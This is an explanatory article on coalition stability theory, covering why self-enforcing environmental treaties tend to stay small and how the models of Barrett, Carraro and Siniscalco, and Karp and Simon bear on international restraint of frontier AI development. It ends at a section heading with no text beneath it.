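# Coalition stability theory: why self-enforcing agreements stay small, and what that means for restraining frontier AI

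## Why treaties must enforce themselves, and how stability is defined

Coalition stability theory is the part of game theory that deals with agreements nobody can enforce. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In this case, the choices are usually those of states deciding whether to join a treaty and stay in it. Economists took up the subject in the early 1990s to study environmental treaties. Every state gains when the world emits less carbon, but each would prefer that the others make the cuts. An agreement is *self-enforcing* if each party keeps to it out of its own interest, without an outside enforcer. *The theory of international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 2005) treats this requirement as the field's central constraint. States that join an agreement and choose their actions jointly form a *coalition*. A coalition of every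 state is the *grand coalition*. In the simplest models, a stable coalition has only two or three members, a finding economists have argued over ever since.

The question now arises for frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work that advances them. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have urged Washington to back an international framework for slowing development, and Axios reported the fear that any lab or country slowing down alone would lose out (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

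### No enforcer above the state

If one firm breaks a contract with another, the injured firm can sue, and a court can make the loser pay. States have no equivalent remedy when a treaty is broken. A chapter from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, which builds on Barrett's early models, notes that an injured state can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can compel the offender to defend itself there or to bear the punishment if it loses.

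A majority of states also cannot force the rest to join a treaty. Under Article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. Article 52 voids any treaty obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force. Once a state has joined, Article 26 obliges it to perform the treaty in good faith, and its right to leave is limited. It may withdraw on the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows withdrawal only where the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires twelve months' notice.

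Where a treaty does have an exit clause, leaving can be very easy. The United States gave notice on 27 January 2025 that it was quitting the Paris Agreement on climate change, with effect one year later, as the United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2025) records. On 27 February 2026 it also gave notice that it was quitting the parent climate convention of 1992, with effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026). Under both treaties, a state that has been a member for three years can leave by giving written notice and waiting a year, without having to give a reason.

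A state can also undermine a treaty from inside, by joining and then cheating. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) distinguishes this compliance problem from the problem of participation. A state decides whether to join at the start, but it decides whether to comply every day, and if it cheats, it can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice. Compliance can therefore be harder to secure than participation. Most models of coalition stability make the generous assumption that members comply, so when they predict small coalitions, they do so even without cheating.

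### Public goods, free riding and the prisoner's dilemma

A *public good* benefits everybody, whether or not they helped to provide it, and one party can enjoy it without leaving less for the rest. National defence is the usual example. Refraining from something harmful can also provide a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases where people pool resources from cases where they constrain themselves, such as by limiting pollution.

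Public goods create an incentive for *free riding*, which means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. According to the encyclopedia, the incentive tends to appear when each party's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, when a party loses more by contributing than it gains from its own contribution, and when its decision has little effect on anyone else's. David Hume argued in 1739 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each can see that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand neighbours cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the others. Much of coalition theory tries to determine the group size at which cooperation starts to fail.

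The *prisoner's dilemma* is the smallest version of the problem. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent. Two states, A and B, that share a polluted sea can face the same dilemma. Suppose each can make a small effort (one unit of abatement, or pollution reduction) or a large effort (two units). Each unit abated by either state is worth 1 to each state. A small effort costs the state that makes it 0.5, and a large effort costs it 2. The table gives A's payoff, then B's.

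| | B: large effort | B: small effort |
|---|---|---|
| **A: large effort** | 2, 2 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A: small effort** | 2.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

If B makes the large effort, A gets 2 by doing the same and 2.5 by making the small effort. If B makes the small effort, A gets 1 from the large effort and 1.5 from the small one. The small effort is therefore better for A in either case (game theorists say that it *dominates*), and the same is true for B. Both make the small effort and get 1.5 each, when they could have had 2 each by making the large one. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no player could gain by changing only its own choice, which can be true even when the outcome is bad for everyone.

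Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher first studied the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). They had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into the Nash equilibrium. John Nash replied that this showed little about a game played once, because players in a repeated game can punish each other for earlier moves. Treaty models also differ in whether they assume one-time or repeated play, and those that predict small coalitions mostly treat joining as a one-time decision.

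An enforcer could resolve the dilemma by fining any state that makes only the small effort. A fine above 0.5 would make the large effort the better choice, whatever the other state did. Thomas Hobbes argued for a sovereign in 1651 on similar grounds, that a power strong enough to punish makes it rational for self-interested people to keep the peace. Nobody can collect such a fine from states, so only the behaviour of other states can deter a state from free riding.

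### The participation game

The table leaves out something that matters in real negotiations. A's choice there has no influence on B's, whereas a state that refuses to join a treaty may well change what the others agree to do. Economists capture this by adding a stage before the abatement decision. Harstad sets out the resulting game in two steps:

1. Every state decides whether to become a member or to stay outside.
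2. The members choose their abatement so as to maximise the sum of their payoffs, while each outsider chooses its own abatement to maximise its own payoff.

In the second stage, the coalition acts like a single large player. Its members consider how their abatement benefits one another, but not how it benefits outsiders. When states decide whether to join, they already know what each possible coalition would do.

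A coalition is *internally stable* if no member would do better by leaving, and *externally stable* if no outsider would do better by joining. It is stable if it passes both tests. Write M(k) for the payoff of a member when the coalition has k members, and O(k) for the payoff of an outsider facing that same coalition. With identical states the conditions are:

- internal stability: M(k) ≥ O(k − 1)
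- external stability: O(k) ≥ M(k + 1)

A member deciding whether to leave compares its current payoff with what it would get as an outsider to a coalition of k − 1, not with what today's outsiders get by free riding on k members. The difference matters because the remaining k − 1 members would have less reason to abate. An outsider deciding whether to join likewise has to consider what a coalition of k + 1 would do. By convention, a coalition with no members counts as internally stable, since nobody can leave it, and the grand coalition counts as externally stable, since nobody remains to join. The "≥" sign means that an indifferent state stays where it is. This matters because ties occur in the standard example, and authors differ on how to break them.

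The test for stability came from the study of cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) considers an industry in which some firms form a cartel and restrict output to raise the price, while a fringe of other firms sells as much as it likes at that price. A fringe firm always earns more than a cartel member. The economist George Stigler had made the same point about mergers in 1950, writing that the promoter of a merger gets from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". Since firms earn more by staying out, it seems that cartels must fall apart.

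D'Aspremont and colleagues showed that this step does not follow, because a firm that leaves the cartel also lowers the price at which it will sell. They proved that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has some stable cartel. The proof starts with a cartel of one, which is internally stable because a lone firm can always fall back on the competitive price. If no fringe firm wants to join, that cartel is stable. If one does, a cartel of two must be internally stable, since a firm that gains by joining would lose by leaving again. The same reasoning applies to each larger cartel until no outside firm wants to join or none is left. The proof does not show that the stable cartel is large, and in their worked example it has three firms, however many more the industry contains. If the firms are so small that no single exit moves the price, no cartel is stable.

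For a treaty, abatement corresponds to the cartel's withheld output, and the cleaner environment to the higher price. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, still credit the two conditions to the cartel paper. They also point out that the conditions implicitly assume states are myopic. A state considering leaving expects the remaining members to adjust their abatement but not to reconsider their own membership. If its exit might lead others to leave, the payoff it expects from leaving changes.

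### The standard example

One set of equations recurs throughout this literature. There are n identical states. State i abates an amount qᵢ, and Q is the total that all n states abate. The payoff of state i is

bQ − c·qᵢ²/2

The first term is the benefit: each unit of abatement is worth b to every state, whoever carries it out, which makes abatement a public good. The second term is the cost, which falls only on the state that abates. Because this cost rises with the square of qᵢ, each unit costs more than the one before, and the next unit costs about c·qᵢ. "Abatement" need not refer to pollution; the FAO notes that the same equations could describe plant protection or a fishery.

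An outsider abates until the cost of another unit equals the benefit it gets from that unit. At that point c·qᵢ = b, so it abates **b/c**. Other states' abatement doesn't affect this choice because it changes neither side of the equation. In a coalition of k states, each unit is worth b to each member, or kb in total. Each member therefore abates until c·qᵢ = kb, which gives **kb/c**. A member of a five-state coalition abates five times as much as an outsider and bears twenty-five times the cost.

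Adding up the k members and the n − k outsiders gives total abatement of (b/c)(k² + n − k). Put that into the payoff equation, measure everything in units of b²/c, and the results are short:

- a member gets M(k) = k²/2 + n − k
- an outsider gets O(k) = k² + n − k − 1/2

In both lines, n − k is the benefit each state gets from the outsiders' abatement. The coalition's abatement gives every state, member or not, a benefit of k². Abating costs a member k²/2, which leaves it k²/2 of that benefit, but it costs an outsider only 1/2. For a given coalition, an outsider is therefore better off than a member by (k² − 1)/2, and this gap grows quickly with the coalition's size.

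For ten states the formulas give the following payoffs, which match the FAO's worked figures once converted to the same units.

| Members (k) | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9.5 | 95 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 95 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 185 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 235 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 455 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 500 |

A coalition of one changes nothing, because its only member maximises its own payoff, as every outsider does. The *gains from cooperation*, meaning total welfare under full cooperation minus total welfare when every state acts alone, are 500 − 95 = 405 in units of b²/c. For n states, the gains are n(n − 1)²/2 in the same units, so they are much larger when abatement is valuable (b is high) and cheap (c is low).

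With two states, the equations reproduce the sea-pollution table. A state makes an effort of one unit alone and two units in a coalition of two. The membership stage removes the dilemma. If A stays out, B is a coalition of one and makes only the smaller effort, so A gets 1.5 instead of the 2.5 it would get if B still made the larger one. Joining gives A 2, so A does better by joining. B's response is a credible punishment because the smaller effort is B's best choice once A stays out.

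That punishment may not be enough in a larger group. In a coalition of five out of ten states, each member gets 17.5, but one that leaves gets 21.5, the payoff of an outsider facing four members, so the coalition fails the internal test. The grand coalition fails by more. A member that leaves it raises its own payoff from 50 to 81.5, while each of the other nine drops from 50 to 41.5, and the ten states together lose 45.

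## The pessimistic view: stable coalitions are small when there is most to gain

In the example with ten states, a coalition of five loses a member. Each of the four that remain gets 14 but would get 15.5 if it left, so another leaves. Once the coalition has shrunk to three, no member gains by leaving.

The pessimistic view, which economists developed in the early 1990s, generalises from results like this one. It holds that free riding keeps coalitions small where cooperation would bring the largest gains, and that large coalitions survive only where the gains would be small. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, called this the "small stable coalitions" thesis and attributed it to Scott Barrett, Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco. He contrasted it with a more optimistic thesis that the grand coalition can be stable.

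### Why the standard example stops at three

With the payoffs of the standard example, the condition for internal stability, M(k) ≥ O(k − 1), becomes

k²/2 + n − k ≥ (k − 1)² + n − (k − 1) − 1/2

The number of states, n, appears once on each side and cancels. Collecting the remaining terms and multiplying by two gives

**k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0**

The left side factors into (k − 1)(k − 3), which is zero or less only when k is from 1 to 3. So no coalition of more than three states is internally stable, no matter how many states there are in the world.

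The reason lies in what a state gains and loses by leaving. With abatement measured in units of b/c, the amount an outsider abates, the leaver cuts its own abatement from k units to one. Each of the other k − 1 members cuts by one unit, because it now takes one fewer state's benefit into account. Total abatement falls by 2(k − 1), so the leaver loses that much benefit, but it saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs.

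| Members before the exit | Cost the leaver saves | Benefit the leaver loses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 49.5 | 18 |

A member's saving from leaving grows with the square of the coalition's size, while its loss grows only in proportion to that size. The other members could deter it from leaving by threatening to cut their own abatement much further, but those cuts would hurt them too, so they would have no reason to make them once the member had left.

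At three members the two columns are equal, so the third member is indifferent between staying and leaving. Coalitions of two and three both pass the internal and external tests. The FAO chapter assumes that an indifferent state joins, which makes three the stable size whenever there are at least three states.

With ten states, each of the three members then gets 11.5 and each of the seven outsiders gets 15.5. Each state would get 50 under full cooperation and 9.5 without any cooperation. The coalition achieves 48 of the 405 units that full cooperation would add, or about 12%. This share falls quickly as the number of states rises, because a coalition of three adds 6(n − 2) units, while the gains from full cooperation grow roughly with the cube of n. With a hundred states, the coalition adds 588 units out of a possible 490,050, or about 0.1%.

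The grand coalition fails even though it would leave every state far better off than no agreement would. In *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1991) therefore required a coalition to be both stable and profitable, meaning that its members do better than they would without any agreement. They found that such coalitions exist but that only a small number of countries join them. The version they published in 1993 is a little less definite, saying that these coalitions "tend to involve a fraction" of the negotiating countries. Both versions add that payments between states could enlarge the coalition, although the later one notes that this requires some form of commitment.

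In a numerical example from Hoel's *International Environment Conventions* (1992), the outcome depends heavily on the condition for joining an agreement. All states have the same costs of cutting emissions, but the damage they suffer ranges evenly from a maximum down to nothing. An agreement requires every member to cut by the same percentage. If states join whenever the agreement leaves them better off than no agreement would, the half with the most to lose from pollution accept a cut of 50%. Under the stricter stability test, only two states cooperate, and the result is hardly any different from having no agreement. Because the states in this example differ, the small coalition can't be explained by the assumption that all states are identical.

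### Where the inverse relation comes from

The standard example supports only part of the pessimistic view. Its stable coalition has three members when b is large and c is small, so that the gains from cooperation are large, but also when b is tiny and c is huge. Showing coalition size vary with the gains requires a different model.

Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997) uses a model in which each state either restrains itself or does not. In the simplest version, a state that restrains itself loses c and gives a benefit of b to every state, including itself. Since c is greater than b, no state restrains itself alone. But c is less than nb, where n is the number of states, so all would be better off if all restrained themselves.

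When a coalition of k states chooses jointly, each member's restraint gives the coalition a total benefit of kb and costs that member c, so the coalition restrains itself only if k is greater than c/b. The stable size is c/b rounded up to a whole number.

Suppose b = 1 and c = 2.5. Two members would each give up 2.5 for a benefit of 2, so a coalition of two does nothing. Three members each give up 2.5 for a benefit of 3 and are 0.5 better off. If one leaves, the other two stop restraining themselves and the leaver ends up with nothing instead of 0.5, so all three stay. A fourth state would give up 2.5 to join and add only 1 to its own benefit, so it stays out.

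If c = 90.5, the same reasoning gives a coalition of 91. Ninety members would not find restraint worthwhile, so if one member leaves, the rest stop restraining themselves too. The table compares three cases with a hundred states and b = 1.

| Cost of restraint (c) | Stable coalition | Gain per state if all restrain | Total gain if all restrain | Total gain the coalition achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
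| 2.5 | 3 | 97.5 | 9,750 | 292.5 |
| 50.5 | 51 | 49.5 | 4,950 | 2,524.5 |
| 90.5 | 91 | 9.5 | 950 | 864.5 |

This is the clearest form of the inverse relation, because the threat to abandon cooperation is least credible when cooperation is most valuable. When the benefits of restraint far exceed its burden, the other members of a large coalition would continue without a state that left, so that state has little to fear from leaving. When the benefits barely exceed the burden, the others would abandon restraint if a state left, which makes the threat of this severe punishment credible.

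Barrett's conclusion that all of the world's 200 or so countries can sustain full cooperation only "when a global agreement isn't really needed" is a little too strong. In the table, the coalition of 91 achieves almost three times as much as the coalition of three, and the coalition of 51 achieves the most of all. But as the gains from cooperation rise, the coalition captures a steadily smaller share of them, which in this model equals the share of states that join. The stable size depends only on the ratio of c to b, so if both become a thousand times larger, the gains do too, but the size stays the same. Ninety-one states could therefore sustain a coalition over a matter of enormous importance, as long as restraint cost each of them nearly as much as it brought.

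The stable coalition also benefits outsiders far more than members. With c = 90.5, each member ends up 0.5 better off and each outsider 91 better off, so every state would prefer to be one of the nine outside while 91 others join. Game theorists call this a game of *chicken*, after the contest in which each driver hopes the other will swerve. The model does not determine which states join if they all choose at the same time. Barrett noted that if they choose in turn, the first nine stay out and the last 91 have to join.

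### When the coalition moves first

Barrett's best-known paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), has two models. In the first, coalition members choose their abatement before outsiders do, an advantage they lack in the standard example. Each additional unit of abatement also brings less benefit than the last. Each state's benefit is b(aQ − Q²/2)/n, where Q is total abatement and a is the level beyond which more is worth nothing. Its cost is still c·qᵢ²/2.

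Because each further unit of abatement is worth less than the last, an outsider now abates less when others abate more. Its *reaction function*, which gives its best level of abatement for each level chosen by the others, slopes downwards. Members that move first can use this by holding back some of their own effort, knowing that the outsiders will make up part of the difference.

A state can therefore lose by leaving. Suppose there are ten states and c is a hundredth of b. In the grand coalition, each state abates about 10% of a. If one leaves, the other nine cut back to 9.7% each, and the leaver's best reply is to raise its own abatement to 11.8%. Because it would abate more outside the coalition than inside, it stays, and the grand coalition is stable. But the states would have done nearly all of this abatement without an agreement, as the table shows (percentages are total abatement as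 a share of a).

| c/b | Every state acts alone | Stable coalition | With the stable coalition | Full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 of 10 | 55% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 4 of 10 | 81% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 10 of 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Large coalitions form in this model when abatement is cheap, whereas in the yes-or-no model they form when restraint is expensive. In both cases, states gain little from cooperating. If abatement is cheap enough, they do most of it on their own, and if restraint is expensive enough, the benefits of even full cooperation barely exceed the costs.

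Barrett placed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, near the low-cost end of the range. In his account, the benefit of a ban to industrial countries was so large relative to its cost that each would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The treaty was needed to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to states outside it.

Pessimists can read other widely signed treaties in a similar way. About 150 countries signed the 1992 climate and biodiversity conventions, and the FAO's economists asked whether these achieved full cooperation or only recorded what states would have done anyway. Either could produce a long list of signatures. For fisheries, the FAO leaned towards the second answer. *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes most fisheries agreements as imposing weak requirements, and quotes a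 1984 judgement by Caldwell that, apart from a convention on North Pacific fur seals, the conservation agreements negotiated before 1970 had plausibly made no significant difference to fisheries and wildlife. This is one scholar's estimate of what would have happened without the treaties, so it is consistent with the theory but does not test it.

The advantage of moving first matters because outsiders' reactions otherwise work against a coalition. *Leakage* is the share of members' restraint that non-members offset by doing more of the restrained activity. Carraro and Marchiori (2004) pointed out in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that leakage strengthens the temptation to free ride if members and outsiders act at the same time. Carraro and Siniscalco had already found that large coalitions can nonetheless be stable where little pollution crosses borders,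 or where pollution from abroad has little effect on how much a state wants to cut its own.

### Why repetition does not settle the matter

All of these models treat membership as a single decision, but real states deal with one another year after year. The *folk theorems* of game theory therefore seem to refute the pessimistic view. They show that if players care enough about the future, repetition can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than it could secure for itself, however many players there are.

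In the standard example with ten states, each state gets 50 a year under full cooperation. If they all adopt the *grim* strategy, each cooperates until anyone cheats and then acts alone for ever. A state that cheats gets 90.5 in the first year, because the other nine have not yet reacted, and 9.5 in every year after that. Compared with cooperating, it gains 40.5 once and then loses 40.5 every year. Cheating therefore leaves a state no better off overall if it values a payoff next year at least half as highly as the same payoff today. This threshold of one half is the same for any number of states, according to the FAO chapter on repeated games. Few governments would discount a year's delay that heavily, so the grim strategy could apparently sustain cooperation among all states.

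Barrett objected that after a state cheats, the nine states that punish it also lose 40.5 a year. All ten would then prefer to drop the punishment and resume cooperating, and nothing stops them from agreeing to do so. A state that foresees this has no reason to fear the threat. Barrett therefore required that an agreement be *renegotiation-proof*, meaning that even after a breach, the states called on to punish must not all prefer some other course. He extended this idea from earlier work on two-player games to games with many players.

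A milder strategy, known as *getting even*, can pass this test. A state cooperates unless it has cheated less often than some other player. After one breach, the cheater makes amends by restraining itself alone for one period while the others take the period off, and then everyone resumes. In the yes-or-no model, each punisher gets b during that period, from the cheater's restraint, and pays nothing. If the punishers forgave the cheater at once, each would get nb − c. They go through with the punishment only if b is at least nb − c, which means that

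**n ≤ 1 + c/b**

At most two states can sustain full cooperation when b = 3 and c = 4, but as many as 150 can when b = 1 and c = 149. For the costs of 2.5 and 90.5 used above, the limits are 3 and 91, the same as the stable sizes in the one-off game. Barrett also found that a gentler punishment, in which only some of the other states stop restraining themselves, could not support more states. The states still restraining themselves would be hurt by the punishment and would rather forgive. Allowing payments among the punishers did not help.

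The one-off and repeated versions give the same limit because the worst a cheating member can do to the others is behave as if it had left. A threat that keeps it in the treaty is therefore also enough to keep it from cheating. Barrett concluded that free riding limits cooperation more than cheating does, although political scientists dispute how far states' compliance depends on threats.

Repetition still helps in some settings. The FAO considered a model with diminishing benefits and a constant cost per unit of abatement, in which no coalition is stable if states play only once. When they play repeatedly and care about the distant future almost as much as the present, many states can sustain full cooperation. The table holds a at 100 and b at 1. Its last column divides the total gains from cooperation by (n − 1)², so that it compares problems involving the same number of states.

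| Cost per unit of abatement | Most states that can sustain full cooperation | Relative gain from cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 67 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 88 | 0.28 |
| 0.65 | 102 | 0.21 |

A hundred states could therefore cooperate fully in the last case but not in the other two. As the gain falls by more than half, the limit rises by half. The FAO took this as further evidence that only small groups can cooperate when the gains are large, but its own figures support that conclusion only if the scale of the problem is held fixed. If a and the cost per unit are both ten times larger, the last row still allows 102 states, and the relative gain rises to 21, more than forty times the gain in the first row. When the number of states exceeds the limit, full cooperation fails, but the repeated game does not determine what the states do instead, and they might still achieve a good deal together.

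### Theorems about one model, patterns across several

The limit of three is proved for the standard example but does not carry over to other benefit and cost functions, so "two or three members" is a poor summary of what the pessimists found. The FAO lists four combinations of benefits and costs that Barrett had tried by 1992. Constant benefits per unit with a different rising cost curve give a stable coalition of two. Diminishing benefits with constant costs give no stable coalition, and diminishing benefits with rising costs can give anything from no coalition to full membership.

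The inverse relation is more durable, though its support is stronger in some models than in others. It is a theorem in the yes-or-no model, where, with n fixed, a lower c/b means a smaller coalition and a larger gain from full cooperation. In other models it first appeared as a pattern in worked examples. One example, in the FAO's chapter on repeated games, concerns rich countries that pay poorer ones to conserve biological diversity. The largest group of donors able to cooperate fully could not be solved for, so the chapter uses simulations. With the benefit parameter held at 10, raising the cost parameter from 0.01 to 0.1 to 1 reduced the limit from 23 donors to 7 to 3, and increased the gain from cooperation among 20 donors from 0.2 to 12.4 to 182.3.

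In the same simulations, a large stable coalition is a sign that there was little to gain from cooperating, but a small gain does not guarantee a large coalition. With the benefit parameter at 1, raising the cost parameter from 1 to 10 cuts the gain from 20.5 to 4.1, yet the limit stays at zero.

*Stable International Environmental Agreements*, by Sartzetakis and Diamantoudi, gave the first formal solution to the main version of the model in which the coalition moves first. It found that when there are five or more states and every state still emits something, the only stable coalitions have two, three or four members. The large coalitions in Barrett's examples fall outside those cases, which is one of several reasons to examine the choice of equations carefully. For thirty years, economists could explain the forces behind the paradox but relied mainly on simulations for the size of stable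 coalitions and for the gains, both possible and achieved. *Barrett's paradox of cooperation*, by Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2024), derived all of these analytically.

The same three economists also tested the result in a broader setting, where states can adapt to climate change as well as cut emissions. Finus, Furini and Rohrer's *The Efficacy of International Environmental Agreements when Adaptation Matters* shows, without assuming a particular payoff equation, that whenever more abatement by some states leads others to do less, stable coalitions are larger if members move first than if everyone moves at the same time. Their finding on the paradox itself still rests on a specific equation and extensive simulations. It held under every combination of assumptions except one, in which cutting emissions makes adaptation more worthwhile instead of less. Finus and his co-authors think that assumption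 lacks empirical support.

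## The view that small coalitions follow from the chosen equations

The pessimists' cost equations shared a feature that economic theory does not require, and Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, argued that this feature accounts for the small coalitions. With other cost curves that economists would also accept, a coalition of any size can be stable, even when there is a great deal to gain. It remains uncertain whether real costs resemble such curves and how much the large coalitions achieve.

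### The shape of the marginal cost curve

Karp and Simon kept the standard example's constant benefit per unit of abatement but did not specify the shape of the cost curve. They split the effect of joining into two steps. First, the newcomer raises its abatement from an outsider's level to that of the existing members, while all other states keep theirs unchanged. This makes the newcomer worse off, because the outsider's level was its own best choice. Then all the members, including the newcomer, raise their abatement further because they now take one more state's benefit into account. The newcomer gains from this second step, and it joins if the gain is at least as large as the loss.

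In the standard example, the kth member loses (k − 2)²/2 in the first step and gains 1/2 in the second. The third member's loss and gain are equal. The fourth would lose 2 to gain 0.5, and the tenth would lose 32 for the same gain.

The gain depends on how much the members raise their abatement when another state joins. That depends on their *marginal cost*, the cost of one more unit of abatement. They raise abatement only a little if marginal cost climbs steeply, and much more if it is nearly flat. A coalition of more than three states therefore requires a range of abatement over which marginal cost rises more slowly than it does at lower levels.

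Karp and Simon proved that without such a stretch no coalition of more than three is stable, and that if marginal cost rises ever more steeply the limit is two. Their proof doesn't depend on a particular cost equation, only on the assumptions that each unit of abatement brings the same benefit and that the first units are cheap enough for a state to abate alone. (Barrett's yes-or-no model doesn't meet the second condition, which is why it can have a coalition of 91.) To this extent, their proof supports the pessimistic result better than the pessimists' own arguments did.

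But economists ordinarily require only that each unit cost at least as much as the one before, and they have no general reason to require that the increases never get smaller. Once Karp and Simon allowed the increases to shrink, they could make a coalition of any size stable, including one of every state. They also showed that when benefits diminish, for any given size, some reduction in costs will support a coalition at least that large.

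### Coal, gas and solar power

Karp and Simon argue that irregular cost curves are to be expected when states have several ways of cutting emissions. In one of their examples, each state burns coal and can switch to gas, which removes part of its emissions, or to solar power, which removes all of them.

Suppose ten states each emit one unit, and each unit removed is worth 1 to every state. Switching from coal to solar removes a state's whole unit at a cost of 5.45. If solar is the only alternative to coal, this is the yes-or-no model again, and the stable coalition has six members.

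Now suppose gas plants can remove half a unit at a cost of 0.9. A coalition of two will use gas, because half a unit is worth 1 to the pair. Switching from gas to solar removes the other half at a further cost of 4.55, which is worthwhile only for a coalition of ten. Each member of that coalition gets 10 − 5.45 = 4.55. If one leaves, the other nine fall back on gas and the leaver gets nine halves, or 4.5, which is slightly less than it would get by staying.

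| | Stable coalition | Technology | Each member gains | All ten states gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before gas | 6 | solar | 0.55 | 27.3 |
| After gas | 2 | gas | 0.1 | 8.2 |
| After gas | 10 | solar | 4.55 | 45.5 |

A cheaper way of cutting emissions can therefore raise membership from six to ten and secure all the gains from cooperation. It can also leave the world worse off than before, because the pair using gas is stable too and the model does not determine which coalition forms. The coalition of ten is also fragile. If solar cost 5.55 instead of 5.45, a member would gain by leaving, and only the pair would be stable. Karp and Simon acknowledge that the stability of large coalitions may be sensitive to such numbers.

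### How much cheaper abatement must become

Karp and Simon also calculated the smallest cost reduction that would make a coalition of a given size stable. They measured a reduction by the area between the old and new marginal cost curves, and considered only changes that do not raise the marginal cost of any unit. If the benefit per unit is constant, the smallest sufficient reduction equals what a member would have gained by leaving at the old costs. In the standard example, this is 1.5 for a coalition of four and 31.5 for a coalition of ten.

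The cost reduction must apply only to units that members abate and outsiders do not. It must also leave unchanged the marginal cost at which a coalition of nine would stop abating, so that the nine would do no more than before if a member left. Each member of the grand coalition then saves 31.5, and a leaver saves nothing. A member's payoff rises from 50 to 81.5, exactly what it would get by leaving, so the grand coalition of ten is stable. The gains from cooperation also rise, from 405 to 720, and the coalition captures all of them. This is a counterexample to the claim that membership falls as the gains from cooperation rise.

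This counterexample is peculiar, though. The reduction removes almost two thirds of a member's total cost, and marginal cost has to stay close to 1 for almost the whole range from the first unit to the ninth, then jump to 9. With such a curve, the states are very nearly willing to do most of the abatement without a treaty, since a state acting alone would lose only 0.5 by abating nine units instead of one. If all ten abated nine units, each would get 81.

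Flattening the upper part of the curve avoids this problem but creates another, a large gap between what members and outsiders abate. Karp and Simon show that a single kink in the standard marginal cost line can stabilise a coalition of any size. For ten states, their formula makes the line 64 times flatter beyond the ninth unit. Each member of the grand coalition then abates 73 units, while an outsider abates one.

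Smooth curves have the same problem. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, let the cost of abatement rise with some power of the amount abated. A power of 2 gives the standard example, with a coalition of three, and any higher power gives a coalition of two. As the power falls towards 1, the stable coalition grows towards full membership. But a power of 1.1 supports only five members, and in the model each of them abates almost ten million times as much as an outsider. This doesn't affect Karp and Sakamoto's narrower point. In their model, the coalition's size moves steadily in one direction as the power changes, but the gains from cooperation do not, so they call the general claim that cooperation is low when it is most valuable unwarranted.

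The pessimists have said little about these curves. Finus and colleagues, in their work on adaptation to climate change, mention Karp and Simon in a footnote as an exception that uses "non-standard" cost functions. The description is fair but does not refute the argument. Some of their own proofs assume that marginal costs and benefits follow straight lines, which rules out the flattening in advance. Karp and Simon concede that favourable cost functions "might be difficult to design in practice". Their examples suggest they are right about large coalitions, although the coal and gas case shows that a coalition can grow modestly without an absurd cost curve.

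### Four members, or all of them

A separate dispute concerns the quadratic model in which the coalition moves first. Barrett had found that stable coalitions in this model could include anywhere from two states to all of them. Rubio and Ulph (2006), in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited*, noted that Barrett's simulations allowed emissions to fall below zero.

Barrett's grand coalition of ten, described earlier, has this problem. If abatement means cutting emissions, then a, the level beyond which more abatement is worth nothing, is the total that all ten states would emit if they made no cuts. Each state can therefore cut at most 10% of a. But the best reply of a state that left the coalition was to abate 11.8% of a, which would have made its emissions negative.

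Sartzetakis and Diamantoudi avoided the problem by considering only cases in which every state still emits something. With ten states, this requires the marginal damage from emissions to rise less than a fifteenth as fast as the marginal benefit of emitting falls. In the example with the grand coalition, the damage rises ten times as fast as the benefit falls, so they exclude that example. They found their limit of four members in the remaining cases.

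Rubio and Ulph kept the cases with steeper damage but did not let emissions fall below zero, and larger coalitions became stable again. In the ten-state example, a state that leaves now abates 10% of a instead of 11.8%, because its emissions stop at zero, and the other nine abate about 9.9% each. The state loses less by leaving than in Barrett's version, but it is still worse off than if it had stayed, so the grand coalition survives.

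The two papers therefore differ in which cases they allow, but their results do not contradict each other. The choice of cases matters because steep damage makes outsiders respond strongly to the coalition, and that response gives a coalition that moves first its power. Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2021), in *International Environmental Agreements and the Paradox of Cooperation*, later derived formulas that generalise many of the results in both papers.

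### Large coalitions that add little

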